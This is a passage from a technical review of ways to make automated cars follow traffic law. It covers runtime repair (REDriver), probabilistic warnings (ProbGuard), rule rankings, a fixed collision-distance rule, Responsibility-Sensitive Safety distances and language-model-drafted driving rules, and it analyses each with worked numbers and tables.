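In S1, Apollo decided not to yield because it predicted that the other vehicle would not obstruct its path. REDriver checks the planned path against the same prediction, so nothing triggers an intervention until the prediction changes, and by then the car is already turning. Sun and colleagues conclude that REDriver cannot reverse the decision not to yield. They give this explanation only for S1, but S2 is also a failure to yield and probably has the same cause. The FixDrive repair for S1 includes the collision rule, which makes Apollo keep larger distances whenever the vehicle in front is close, even if it predicts no crash.

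Sun and colleagues give no reason for REDriver's failures in S7 and S8. S8 is puzzling because S5 also involves an obstacle and a missed lane change, yet REDriver passed every run there. The difference may be due to the formulas. A repair can change only variables that appear in the specification, and the requirement to finish the journey includes only speed and closeness to the destination. REDriver could therefore move the car forward, but nothing in the formula would make it change lanes. By contrast, Article 44, which applies in S5, concerns the use of lanes.

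The 100s in the last column result from how the researchers chose the repairs. They tested each generated repair in the scenario that had prompted it, counted it as successful only if the car committed no violation, and reported pass rates only for the successful repairs. They made no comparable selection for REDriver. The column shows that each scenario has at least one set of μDrive rules that works, which is still useful to know for the four scenarios where REDriver always failed.

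Wang and colleagues translated FixDrive's rules into AgentSpec and reported 100% compliance in the same eight scenarios. This confirms that AgentSpec can express the rules and that Apollo can carry them out. It is little evidence of how the car would behave in other scenarios, because the rules came from these eight. Wang and colleagues held out no driving scenarios for testing the FixDrive rules, although when a language model wrote AgentSpec rules for the code-writing program and the household robot, they showed it a tenth of the cases and tested the rules on the rest.

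### Intervening before a breach is certain

REDriver evaluates one forecast of the drive, and S1 shows what happens when that forecast is wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, instead estimate how likely a breach is, based on how earlier drives turned out. Their system, ProbGuard, works as follows:

1. It reduces each moment of a drive to a set of predicates, such as whether the light is red, the line is close and the car has stopped. Each combination of answers is a state.
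2. It counts how often one state follows another in recorded drives, which gives a probability for each move. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.
3. For a duty with a deadline, it adds a countdown that starts when the duty applies. If the countdown runs out before the car complies, the model enters a violation state.
4. During a drive, it calculates the probability that the car will never reach a violation state, and warns if this falls below a threshold.

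Suppose that in ten recorded approaches to a yellow light, the car stopped six times and drove through unlawfully four times. If the current approach is in the same state, the probability of staying lawful is 0.6. This would produce a warning with a threshold of 0.7 but not with one of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on seven scenarios in which Apollo breaks a requirement, and compared its warnings with REDriver's. The table shows how many seconds before the breach each system warned, on average. The two systems' thresholds are on different scales, but a higher threshold makes either monitor more cautious.

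| Requirement | ProbGuard 0.3 | ProbGuard 0.5 | ProbGuard 0.7 | REDriver 0.8 | REDriver 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 38, yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| Article 51, red light (first case) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| No collision (first case) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Article 51, red light (second case) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Article 51, red light (third case) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
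| No collision (second case) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| Article 53, congestion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported | not reported |

ProbGuard gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, at a threshold where it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. Of the three thresholds, only 0.3 produced no false alarms. At that threshold, ProbGuard gave more than six seconds' warning in four scenarios and less than one second in the other three. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second, and Wang and colleagues suggest running it only every half-second to a second. A warning 0.34 seconds before a collision might then come too late, and a warning 0.01 seconds before certainly would.

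The time limit in the specification may also lengthen some of the warnings. ProbGuard's version of the yellow-light duty gives the car ten seconds to stop. If the breach is recorded when those ten seconds run out, they make up most of the 15.84 seconds of warning, and the car could have driven through the junction well before the recorded breach.

The scenarios made prediction easier. Wang and colleagues built a separate model for each one from 30 recorded drives, although they calculate that a formal guarantee of accuracy would take between 185 and 1,016. On a real road, a car rarely has 30 recordings of the situation it is entering. The scenarios also come from μDrive's test set, in which Apollo breaks the law more often than not, so a breach is already the likely outcome based on its past drives.

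The driving experiment measured warnings but did not test whether the car could use them to avoid a breach. Wang and colleagues did let ProbGuard intervene in a household robot's actions. The strictest setting, which stopped the robot whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, cut unsafe outcomes from 41% to 3% but also cut completed tasks from 59% to 10%. A car that stopped this readily would obstruct traffic, so an early warning is most useful when it leads to a mild action such as slowing down.

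### Building the law into the planner

All of these methods correct or steer a planner from outside. The alternative is to include the law in the calculation that produces the path. Many planners search for the path with the lowest cost, a number that combines considerations such as delay and discomfort. Manas and colleagues describe two ways to add a traffic rule to this search. A hard constraint removes every path that breaks the rule, while a penalty keeps such a path but raises its cost. A planner that first chooses a manoeuvre can also exclude unlawful ones, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone.

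The planner then works out speed, position and steering together, so it avoids the inconsistent paths that REDriver can produce. It still depends on predictions of what others will do. A hard constraint can also leave it with no path at all. If fog comes down while the car is doing 80 km/h, no physically possible path is below 30 km/h from the first moment. The usual remedy is a slack variable, an amount by which the path may exceed the limit at a price:

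speed ≤ 30 + s, with a penalty that grows with s.

The planner can now brake towards 30 km/h, and s shrinks to zero as it does. But someone has to set the penalty on s, and penalties that work in one situation can fail badly in another.

Suppose a crate falls onto the road and the car cannot stop in time. A solid line, which drivers must not cross, separates the car from an empty lane. The planner's penalties are 1 point per km/h of impact speed, 50 points per metre across the line and 1 point per second of delay.

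| Option | Impact speed (km/h) | Distance over the line (m) | Delay (s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 20 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Brake and swerve slightly | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 45 |
| Swerve widely | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 78 |

With these penalties, the planner hits the crate to avoid crossing the line. A penalty of 100 points per km/h of impact would correct this case, but the engineer would have to check the penalties against every other combination of rules.

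### Ranking rules that conflict

Ranking rules avoids the need to give them numerical weights. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rulebook as a set of rules ordered by priority, each with a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. Censi and colleagues used rulebooks on nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

Suppose the ranking for the crate is:

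1. Avoid collisions, measured by impact speed.
2. Do not cross a solid line, measured by distance over it.
3. Make progress, measured by delay.

The planner compares the options on the first rule and rejects braking in lane. The two swerves tie at zero impact, so it compares them on the second rule and chooses the slight swerve. The wide swerve would save two seconds, but the planner compares delays only if options tie on both higher rules.

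The same ranking works poorly when a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car has plenty of room to stop. Waiting behind the van involves no impact and no crossing, so it ranks above driving around it, even if the wait lasts an hour. The earlier penalties would have handled this case well, because driving around, with 0.8 metres over the line and five seconds of delay, adds up to 45 points, which is less than the penalty for waiting a minute. Ranking progress above the solid-line rule would free the car, but it would then cross solid lines to save a few seconds. An exception is a better solution. Manas and colleagues describe a framework in which the ban on crossing has an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle, and a monitor can record that the exception applied.

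A rulebook may also leave some pairs of rules unranked. If one path is better on the first rule and another is better on the second, the rulebook doesn't determine which path to take. Later work, which Manas and colleagues also describe, requires every rule to be comparable with every other, so the engineer has to decide how each pair compares in advance.

Recent research builds these rankings into the planner's calculations. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), for example, uses slack variables in tiers of priority. In model predictive control (MPC), the software repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out only the beginning of each plan.

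Even with better calculation, it remains unsettled who should choose the order. Few people would object to crossing a painted line to avoid a crash, but other pairs of rules are harder to rank. According to Manas and colleagues, Censi and colleagues rank ethical considerations above traffic law, and traffic law above local customs such as taking turns where two lanes merge. In Germany, however, taking turns at a merge is a legal duty, and it conflicts with another rule in the same code. A custom in one country may therefore belong a level higher in another, and deciding where it belongs requires interpreting the law.

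The right order can also change from one drive to the next. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for conflicting rules, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put making progress ahead of the rules of the road and briefly drive against the traffic. It groups rules so that users can reorder whole groups at once. It also includes a method that starts from a default ranking and swaps the priorities of groups until the ranking agrees as closely as possible with people's judgements of sample drives. This may produce behaviour that people like but that is illegal. For example, if most of the judges prefer a car that keeps up with speeding traffic, the method could move the speed limit down the ranking.

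When a human driver crosses a solid line to avoid a crash, a court can decide afterwards, on the facts of the case, whether necessity justified it. A ranking fixes the answer beforehand for every car that uses the software. Setting a ranking is therefore closer to legislating than to making a split-second choice at the wheel, which is a reason for a public authority to approve at least the rankings that affect other road users.

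Even without a ranking, the software has to do something when its rules conflict. In μDrive, a new rule doesn't take effect if it would change a setting that an active rule already controls. If a rider's motorway rule has set the maximum speed to 100 km/h and fog then appears, the 30 km/h rule for fog stays inactive. If both rules trigger at the same moment, the language definition allows either to take effect. The rider's latest direct command overrides both. None of these outcomes depends on which rule is legally more important.

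## Why a collision rule covers cases nobody listed

Most of AgentSpec's driving rules implement one requirement each, such as keeping below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the collision rule does not refer to any legal duty. Wang and colleagues give it a single condition, `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)`, which the program checks whenever the state of the vehicle or its surroundings changes. If the vehicle in front is closer than ten metres, the planner receives five new settings.

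| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| `follow_dist(10)` | the gap, in metres, to a vehicle that the car is following |
| `yield_dist(15)` | the gap to a vehicle that the car is giving way to |
| `overtake_dist(20)` | the gap to a vehicle that the car is overtaking |
| `obstacle_stop_dist(10)` | how far short of an obstacle the car stops |
| `obstacle_decrease_ratio(1)` | how strongly the car responds to an obstacle |

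The name of the last setting leaves it unclear whether 1 is the strongest response or no change at all.

Wang and colleagues call this rule manually defined, but the same condition and all five values appear in FixDrive, where a language model produced them. There, the rule is one of two that together repair a single scenario, in which Apollo turns on green without yielding and crashes. The other rule changes how far from a red light the car stops. Since Apollo enters the junction on green, the collision rule probably accounts for most of the repair's effect.

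FixDrive's version of the rule has no event that ends it. Wang and colleagues define μDrive so that such a setting lasts until a later rule overrides it. One close vehicle could therefore make the car keep larger distances for the rest of the drive. The vehicle in front is already closer than 15 metres when the rule first applies, so the 15 and 20 metre settings help mainly with the vehicles that come after it.

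### One physical state, many duties

The red-light specification applies only if the light is red, the line is close and the car is not turning right. The collision rule's only condition is a distance, so it applies at a roundabout, in a car park and behind a bus that pulls out, under Chinese law or any other.

The rule also applies before almost every crash into a vehicle ahead, because the gap between two vehicles shrinks continuously and a car cannot hit the one in front without first coming within ten metres of it. The driver may have failed to yield, followed too closely or driven too fast for the fog. Legislators wrote separate duties for these mistakes, but all of them can lead to the same physical state, which the rule's condition describes.

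The rule's wording therefore determines which cases it covers, regardless of which scenarios were chosen. Traffic codes contain similarly general rules, such as the Dutch ban on endangering traffic. The collision rule is a crude and much narrower version of such a duty that defines "endanger" only by distance.

The same wording makes the rule apply when nobody has done anything wrong. In a queue at a traffic light, almost every car is within ten metres of the next. The rule applies equally to that queue and to a driver about to cause a crash, because it includes none of the facts that distinguish them in law.

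### Applying, changing the drive, preventing the crash

Wang and colleagues write that the rule's coverage extends beyond the dataset. This could mean that the rule applies in other situations, that it changes how the car drives in them, or that it prevents crashes there.

That the rule applies follows from its condition, provided that the perception module detects the other vehicle and places it in front.

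The rule changes the planner's settings but doesn't operate the brakes, so whether the driving changes depends on the planner. If the car was already going to stop 12 metres short of an obstacle, a minimum of 10 metres makes no difference. The distances for following, yielding and stopping may also have no effect unless the planner treats the other vehicle as one to follow, yield to or stop for.

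Preventing the crash also takes enough road. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to test whether a crash was preventable by replaying it. The other vehicle repeats its recorded movements while the tested car drives under different control. The crash was preventable if at least one physically possible way of driving avoids it. A stricter version allows the car only to brake or change speed along its original path. If one braking policy fails, the crash may still have been preventable by braking earlier or by steering.

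A researcher could measure the collision rule's coverage by replaying a varied set of crashes with only that rule switched on and counting how many of the preventable ones it prevents. Wang and colleagues state that the rule has wider coverage, but they did not run such a test. The perfect pass rates on the eight scenarios are not evidence of wider coverage, because those scenarios are the dataset.

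### The nearest evidence: 269 stock scenarios

FixDrive comes closest to a wider test. Sun and colleagues applied all 22 repairs generated for the eight scenarios to the 269 scenarios that Apollo's developers supply on three maps. These scenarios cover everyday city driving, such as passing traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians, changing lanes and making U-turns.

| Map | Scenarios | Journeys completed, before → after | Accidents, before → after | Closest distance to an obstacle, before → after (m) |
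|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunnyvale | 114 | 108 → 112 | 7 → 6 | 6.74 → 6.90 |
| San Mateo | 103 | 94 → 95 | 1 → 1 | 6.85 → 7.45 |
| Apollo Virtual | 52 | 42 → 46 | 1 → 1 | 4.06 → 4.39 |
| Total | 269 | 244 → 253 | 9 → 8 | |

After the repairs, Apollo still completed every journey it had completed before, which is reassuring for a rule that applies in every queue. It also completed nine of the 25 journeys it had previously failed. Sun and colleagues explain that in some of these, Apollo had stopped too close behind a stationary vehicle to drive around it, and a larger following distance gave it room. The collision rule should increase following distance in this way, although here the benefit was a completed journey rather than an avoided crash.

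The evidence on crashes is weak, because a drop from nine accidents to eight could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues report that other road users caused all the remaining accidents, typically by hitting the car from behind after it had stopped at its destination.

The test also can't isolate the effect of the collision rule, because all 22 repairs ran together. On the journeys that Apollo had completed without the repairs, the average closest distance to an obstacle rose by 16 to 60 centimetres, as one would expect from a rule about distances. But the car also drove faster on average and spent less time standing still. On the Apollo Virtual map, the average stopping time fell from about 14 seconds to six. Larger gaps alone would not obviously cause these changes, so other repairs probably contributed. Running the same scenarios twice more, once with only the collision rule and once with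 only the other 21 repairs, would separate the effects.

### Is ten metres enough?

Suppose the vehicle ahead is stationary, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking. The distance it needs is:

speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking)

The last column below shows how fast the car would be going when it reached the other vehicle if it began to respond only at ten metres.

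| Speed (km/h) | Travelled before braking (m) | Travelled while braking (m) | Total (m) | Speed at impact (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 10 | none |
| 40 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 16 | 30 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 16.1 | 23 | 45 |
| 72 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 43 | 72 |

At 30 km/h, a car can just stop within ten metres. At 50 km/h, the rule would reduce the impact speed by only 5 km/h. At 72 km/h, the default maximum speed that Sun and colleagues give for Apollo's planner, the car would hit the other vehicle before it began to brake.

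The stock scenarios could hardly have revealed this, because the car's average top speed on the three maps was only about 22 to 33 km/h, and at those speeds it needs roughly 6 to 12 metres to stop. A rule could do well in all 269 scenarios and still fail on an ordinary 50 km/h road.

The planner normally detects a stationary vehicle from much farther than ten metres away and slows down without any extra rule. The table therefore describes a case in which the planner has made a mistake, such as predicting that the other vehicle would move away. Such mistakes are rare, but they are the reason engineers add a collision rule.

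A car needs a smaller gap behind a moving vehicle than behind a stationary one, because the moving vehicle also takes some distance to stop. If both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h and the front one brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car behind needs a gap of about 11 metres. Ten metres is nearly enough in steady town traffic, but it is less than half of what the car needs when it approaches the end of a queue at the same speed.

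### A distance that grows with speed

The obvious improvement is to make the distance depend on the speeds of both vehicles, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes RSS, which the three developed at the company Mobileye. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five informal rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

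For two cars in one lane, the safe distance comes from imagining the worst that the model allows:

1. The car in front, travelling at speed u, brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. It stops after u² / 2B.
2. The car behind, travelling at speed v, takes a time ρ to respond. It may be accelerating at that moment, at a rate of up to a, so it covers v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² and reaches a speed of v + a × ρ.
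3. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and stops after another (v + a × ρ)² / 2b.
4. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances.

This gives:

safe distance = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Maierhofer and colleagues used a similar formula for German motorways, but it leaves out the acceleration during the response time.

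The calculation can rule out a collision on the way by comparing only where the cars stop, because the model assumes that b is smaller than B. Once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model's logic, quotes sample values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. These values give the following safe distances.

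| Speed of the rear car (km/h) | Front car at the same speed (m) | Front car stationary (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| 72 | 34.1 | 59.1 |

AgentSpec's fixed ten metres is far more than the car needs in a slow queue and far less than it needs at 50 km/h. Some of these distances are longer than those in the earlier calculation because Hasuo's sample value for the rear car is for comfortable braking, not emergency braking.

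### Why a check of the present moment covers the whole drive

A safe distance is useful only with an instruction for what to do when the gap becomes too small, which in RSS is called the proper response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must not set off again until the gap is safe.

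Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these instructions never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and the two cannot collide while the gap stays safe. When the gap first starts to become too small, it still equals the safe distance. The formula for that distance allows for everything the front car might do next, so the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same reasoning then applies to the rest of the drive, however long it is.

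In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this reasoning with a theorem prover. Their proof relies on one statement that remains true throughout: if both cars braked now, the rear one at b and the front one at B, the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car. They also generated monitors that compare measurements from a drive with the model, because the proof does not cover a car that moves in ways the model excludes.

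The guarantee holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B, and the rear car responds within ρ and can brake at b. Even then, other people can cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a multi-lane road, which can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident. Hasuo adds that the model excludes freak events, such as a comet stopping the front car instantly.

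The AgentSpec rule also has a condition and a response, but no proof connects them. An engineer could replace `front_vehicle_closer_than(10)` with a predicate that calculates the RSS distance from the current speeds. The rule would then act earlier on fast roads and not trigger in slow queues. The guarantee would still not apply, because the proof requires the car to brake at b after ρ seconds, whereas the rule only changes settings and leaves the braking to the planner.

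### One definition of danger for 24 scenarios

RSS can also be used to test whether one physical condition can cover many situations. ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based testing of automated vehicles, lists 24 ways in which other motorway traffic can put a vehicle at risk. They are formed by combining three types of road section (main carriageway, merging zone and exit zone), two actions by the tested vehicle (keep or change lane) and four actions by the other vehicle (cut in, cut out, speed up or slow down).

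Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, wrote all 24 in signal temporal logic. Each formula has three parts joined by "and":

safe at first ∧ road section ∧ disturbance

The disturbance always includes the same definition of danger:

G[0,m]( gap along the lane too small ∧ gap to the side too small )

"Too small" means below the RSS distance, which has a separate formula for sideways movement. The value m is how long the danger must last. In a cut-in, for example, the other vehicle starts in a different lane, danger arises, and that vehicle ends up in front of the tested one. The definition of danger contains nothing specific to the scenario. Reimann and colleagues first tried a looser definition, but it matched vehicles that were too far apart to affect each other.

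With a response time of 0.6 seconds and the two braking rates set to 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the RSS distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. A search of drone recordings of German motorways found 99,656 pairs of cars that came closer than the RSS distance at some point. In 32,398 of these cases, the recording also shows the pair at a safe distance beforehand.

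| Reading of the standard | Cases matched, out of 32,398 |
|---|---|
| Literal | 24,038 (74.2%) |
| Also counting a vehicle that is itself speeding up or slowing down | 30,288 (93.5%) |
| Also allowing more relative positions of the two vehicles | 31,139 (96.1%) |

The literal reading missed a quarter of the cases because the standard describes speeding up and slowing down only as a difference in speed between the two vehicles. Reimann and colleagues could test only seven of the 24 formulas because the recordings show no merging or exit zones and their program could not handle a scenario with three vehicles.

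The 96.1% measures how well the list of scenarios accounts for breaches of the RSS distance, not how many of those breaches were dangerous. Precision was 100% by construction, because every formula included the same danger condition that decided which recordings counted as correct matches. Other definitions of danger give very different totals. Reimann and colleagues count 9,364 cut-ins in the recordings. An earlier study they cite found 7,219 when it required a time gap of less than two seconds, and only 144 when it required the vehicles to be less than four seconds from colliding.

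One definition of danger worked in every scenario that Reimann and colleagues tested, which supports the claim that a rule about distance applies widely. But drivers in ordinary motorway traffic violated the RSS safe distance tens of thousands of times, so a violation is weak evidence that a crash was coming.

### Who chooses the worst case

The most serious objection to RSS concerns its parameters. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the vehicle needs to know how well it and the vehicle in front can brake, which varies greatly with the road and the conditions. Under Hasuo's values, the safe distance between two cars at 50 km/h is 18 metres. If snow halves both braking rates, the distance rises to 33 metres. If only the rear car has poor grip, it rises to 45. A car that always allows for this last case will hold up traffic, but one that doesn't may crash when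 it has less grip than the car in front.

Defenders of RSS reply that nobody can drive on the worst conceivable assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says that a vehicle that had to avoid a crash in every situation would have to assume that the car in front has the best brakes in the world. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if B, the assumed braking of the car in front, is infinite, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow. They want regulators to set the values because these determine what road users may assume about one another. The researchers who formalised the German and Chinese rules left such choices to the user.

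Recent work tries to adjust the parameters to the conditions. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how traffic will move, uses different values for motorways and cities and infers braking and acceleration limits from recorded traffic. This makes the distances more realistic, but many of the drivers in the German recordings followed too closely, and a system that learns from such drivers may do the same. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites calibration studies in which values fitted to average human driving were not cautious enough in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. It proposes adapting the safety margins during the drive with a model that interprets camera images.

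The response time can change too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to vehicles that rely on a remote computer for part of the driving. If the connection adds a tenth of a second to the response time, the safe distance at 50 km/h grows by about two metres under Hasuo's values.

The RSS distances suit a car on a public road but may be too long for testing. *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes a tool that searches for dangerous scenarios, calls them intentionally conservative. The search needs situations much closer to the physical limit, so the tool uses a shorter distance based on what the brakes can do.

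RSS has also drawn criticism as a way of assigning blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that a driver may help someone by departing from the proper response. Suppose a lorry is sliding towards the back of a car, and the car's driver speeds up to give it room but gets too close to the car in front. Under RSS, the driver has responded improperly. RSS doesn't require a car to make way for one behind because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, the car could then have one duty to accelerate and another to brake. Without a duty to the vehicle behind, it can calculate a limit for each surrounding vehicle separately and obey the strictest.

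Reachability analysis works without a distance formula. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses it to calculate which positions and speeds the car could reach at each moment of the next few seconds without entering space that others are predicted to occupy or breaking the encoded traffic rules. If there are none at some moment, the planned manoeuvre is unsafe or unlawful, and the program tries another or falls back on an emergency plan. The method accounts for the side as well as the front, and for steering as well as braking. Its guarantee depends on correctly predicting what others will do, and a wrong prediction led Apollo to turn without yielding.

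### What a distance to the vehicle ahead cannot catch

AgentSpec's rule covers less than the requirement behind it because its condition checks only the vehicle in front. FixDrive's "no collision" formula forbids any other road user from coming within 0.1 metres of the autonomous vehicle on any side.

A vehicle crossing from the side may count as in front only at the last moment. At 50 km/h it covers ten metres in about 0.7 seconds, which leaves the autonomous car little time to receive new settings, plan a new path and slow down. Retaining a larger yielding distance set during an earlier encounter could help, but only if the planner has decided to yield.

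The rule can do little about a vehicle approaching from behind. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the distance in a rear-end collision depends on the following driver. Braking hard for a vehicle ahead may make such a collision more likely. A driver who follows at the RSS distance relies on the car in front braking no harder than B, and loses the protection of that distance if the car brakes harder to protect itself. Hasuo therefore requires a car's proper response to respect the same principles that it relies on other drivers to follow.

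The condition may also fail to cover pedestrians and cyclists, depending on what the software counts as a vehicle. μDrive has a separate condition for the distance to an obstacle and an event for a detected pedestrian, so an engineer could write an additional rule for them. The engineer would need to reconsider the ten-metre distance, because a pedestrian can step off a kerb two metres from the car.

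The largest gap in a collision rule is unlawful driving that harms nobody. The rule never applies to a car that runs a red light at an empty junction, or does 60 km/h in thick fog on an empty road, because the car never comes near another vehicle. Only two of AgentSpec's eight scenarios are crashes. A collision rule covers violations of many articles, but only those that end in a collision with a vehicle ahead.

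### When stopping is the breach

A rule that keeps the car away from others will often make it stop, which the law sometimes forbids. In the scenario for Article 44, Apollo stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane although the lane to the right is free. Stopping ten metres from the obstacle would still break the law, because the car needs to change lane. The larger gap may give it room to do so, as it did behind the stationary vehicles in the stock scenarios. A language model wrote a cruder rule for AgentSpec that stops the car suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which leaves less room to change lane.

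Under FixDrive's "finish the journey" requirement, a long stop is itself a failure, so a car that waits at a safe distance behind a parked van will eventually violate the requirement.

Suppose the light is green but a queue begins just beyond the junction. A car that obeys only the collision rule can enter and stop in the middle of the junction, keeping the required ten metres from the last vehicle but blocking cross traffic. Article 53 requires the car to wait before the junction, even though the nearest vehicle is still much more than ten metres away.

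A fixed distance can also make the jam worse. Twenty cars, each five metres long, occupy about 140 metres of road with two-metre gaps and about 300 metres with ten-metre gaps. The longer queue is more likely to reach back into the previous junction. The RSS distance shrinks almost to zero when the cars stop, so the queue can close up, but neither rule requires a car to stay out of the junction.

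## Having a language model draft the rules

People wrote the formulas described so far, one article of the law at a time. A large language model, a program that generates text or code from written instructions, can produce a draft in seconds. It can draft a formula for checking drives, or an enforcement rule for changing them, from the text of a statute. It can also use the record of a drive that went wrong to draft a repair that keeps the car from repeating the mistake.

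In each case the model runs before the drive, and an ordinary program applies the result on the road. Sun and colleagues designed FixDrive this way because language models respond slowly and their answers vary. Models may also be better at writing rules than at applying them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models misjudged cases under provisions with exceptions within exceptions. When a model wrote the rules and a solver (a program that works out what logical formulas imply) applied them, the results matched the benchmark's own formal rules in all 225 cases.

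### From a statute to an enforcement rule

For AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues tested whether o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, could write the rules instead of people. Their prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules with the code for their conditions. Because there were only eight driving scenarios, they gave o1 the six requirements but no worked driving cases, though they did provide worked cases in the other two domains. It wrote six rules, which prevented the violation in five of the eight scenarios. A different outcome in one scenario would change the pass rate by 12.5 percentage points.

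The rules failed in both traffic-light scenarios because they did not specify the right behaviour for the light. Article 38 is hard to turn into a useful rule. Whether the car should stop or keep going depends on the light's colour and the car's position, and Apollo already has code for this. A useful rule has to correct that code by changing a setting, such as how far before the line the car stops, but the statute contains no information about Apollo's settings.

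The other failure concerned bad weather. The rule o1 wrote for Article 46 applied the 30 km/h limit only in the fast lane, so Apollo still drove too fast in the other lanes. Wang and colleagues don't explain where the extra condition came from, but o1 may have carried it over from Article 44, another of the six requirements, which concerns the fast lane.

The collision rule that o1 wrote is crude. It stops the car suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. With the response time and braking assumed earlier for the ten-metre rule, the car can stop in that distance only from about 19 km/h or less. If the rule counts obstacles beside the lane, a street lined with parked cars would also trigger it constantly and needlessly. The scenario still counted as a success because the test was whether the car crashed.

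The household robot's rules had similar faults. Given the guideline not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Some rules in the code-writing tests were too narrow and covered only the sensitive files named in the examples.

Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky household tasks, but they also call this figure precision, which normally means the share of stopped tasks that were risky. They report a recall of 70.96%, which by the usual definition means the rules failed to stop about 29% of risky tasks.

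### From a recorded violation to a repair

FixDrive gives the model evidence of what went wrong as well as the text of the law. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, in a process with five steps:

1. A program finds two moments in the recorded drive. The violation is the first moment at which the robustness of the drive so far is zero or less. The near miss is the first moment at which robustness falls to a chosen threshold. If the speed limit is 60 km/h and the threshold is 5, the near miss comes when the car reaches 55 km/h.
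2. The program takes a picture of Apollo's display at each moment. The display shows the road from above, with other road users' speeds, distances and predicted paths, as well as the traffic light and the planner's decisions.
3. It adds a short text with the weather, the original wording of the law, the time between the two pictures and Apollo's default settings. The text also asks the model to suppose that it is a driver.
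4. The model fills in a structured form that allows only valid μDrive rules.
5. The simulator replays the scenario with the new rule switched on.

The form prevents grammatical errors, but a grammatical rule can still be useless, so the replay is essential. Sun and colleagues tested 20 repairs for each scenario in the replay. They also tested a version that described the two moments in text instead of pictures. The table compares both versions with o1's rules, although o1 produced only one set of rules and was not given the scenarios.

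| | What Apollo does wrong | o1, from the requirements | FixDrive repairs that worked, with images | With text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | turns on green without yielding | prevented | 30% | 5% |
| S2 | turns left at a stop sign without yielding | prevented | 50% | 0% |
| S3 | enters the junction on yellow | not prevented | 45% | 5% |
| S4 | enters the junction on red | not prevented | 100% | 15% |
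| S5 | stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | prevented | 20% | 0% |
| S6 | exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain | not prevented | 100% | 100% |
| S7 | approaches a jammed junction | prevented | 50% | 20% |
| S8 | gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | prevented | 15% | 0% |

On average, 82% of FixDrive's repairs worked in the three scenarios that o1's rules did not prevent, compared with 33% in the other five. A record of the red-light or fog scenario shows the model which behaviour to correct, and changing one or two settings may be enough. Getting around an obstacle is harder, and Sun and colleagues note that Apollo's own caution can stop it from overtaking even when the repair is sound.

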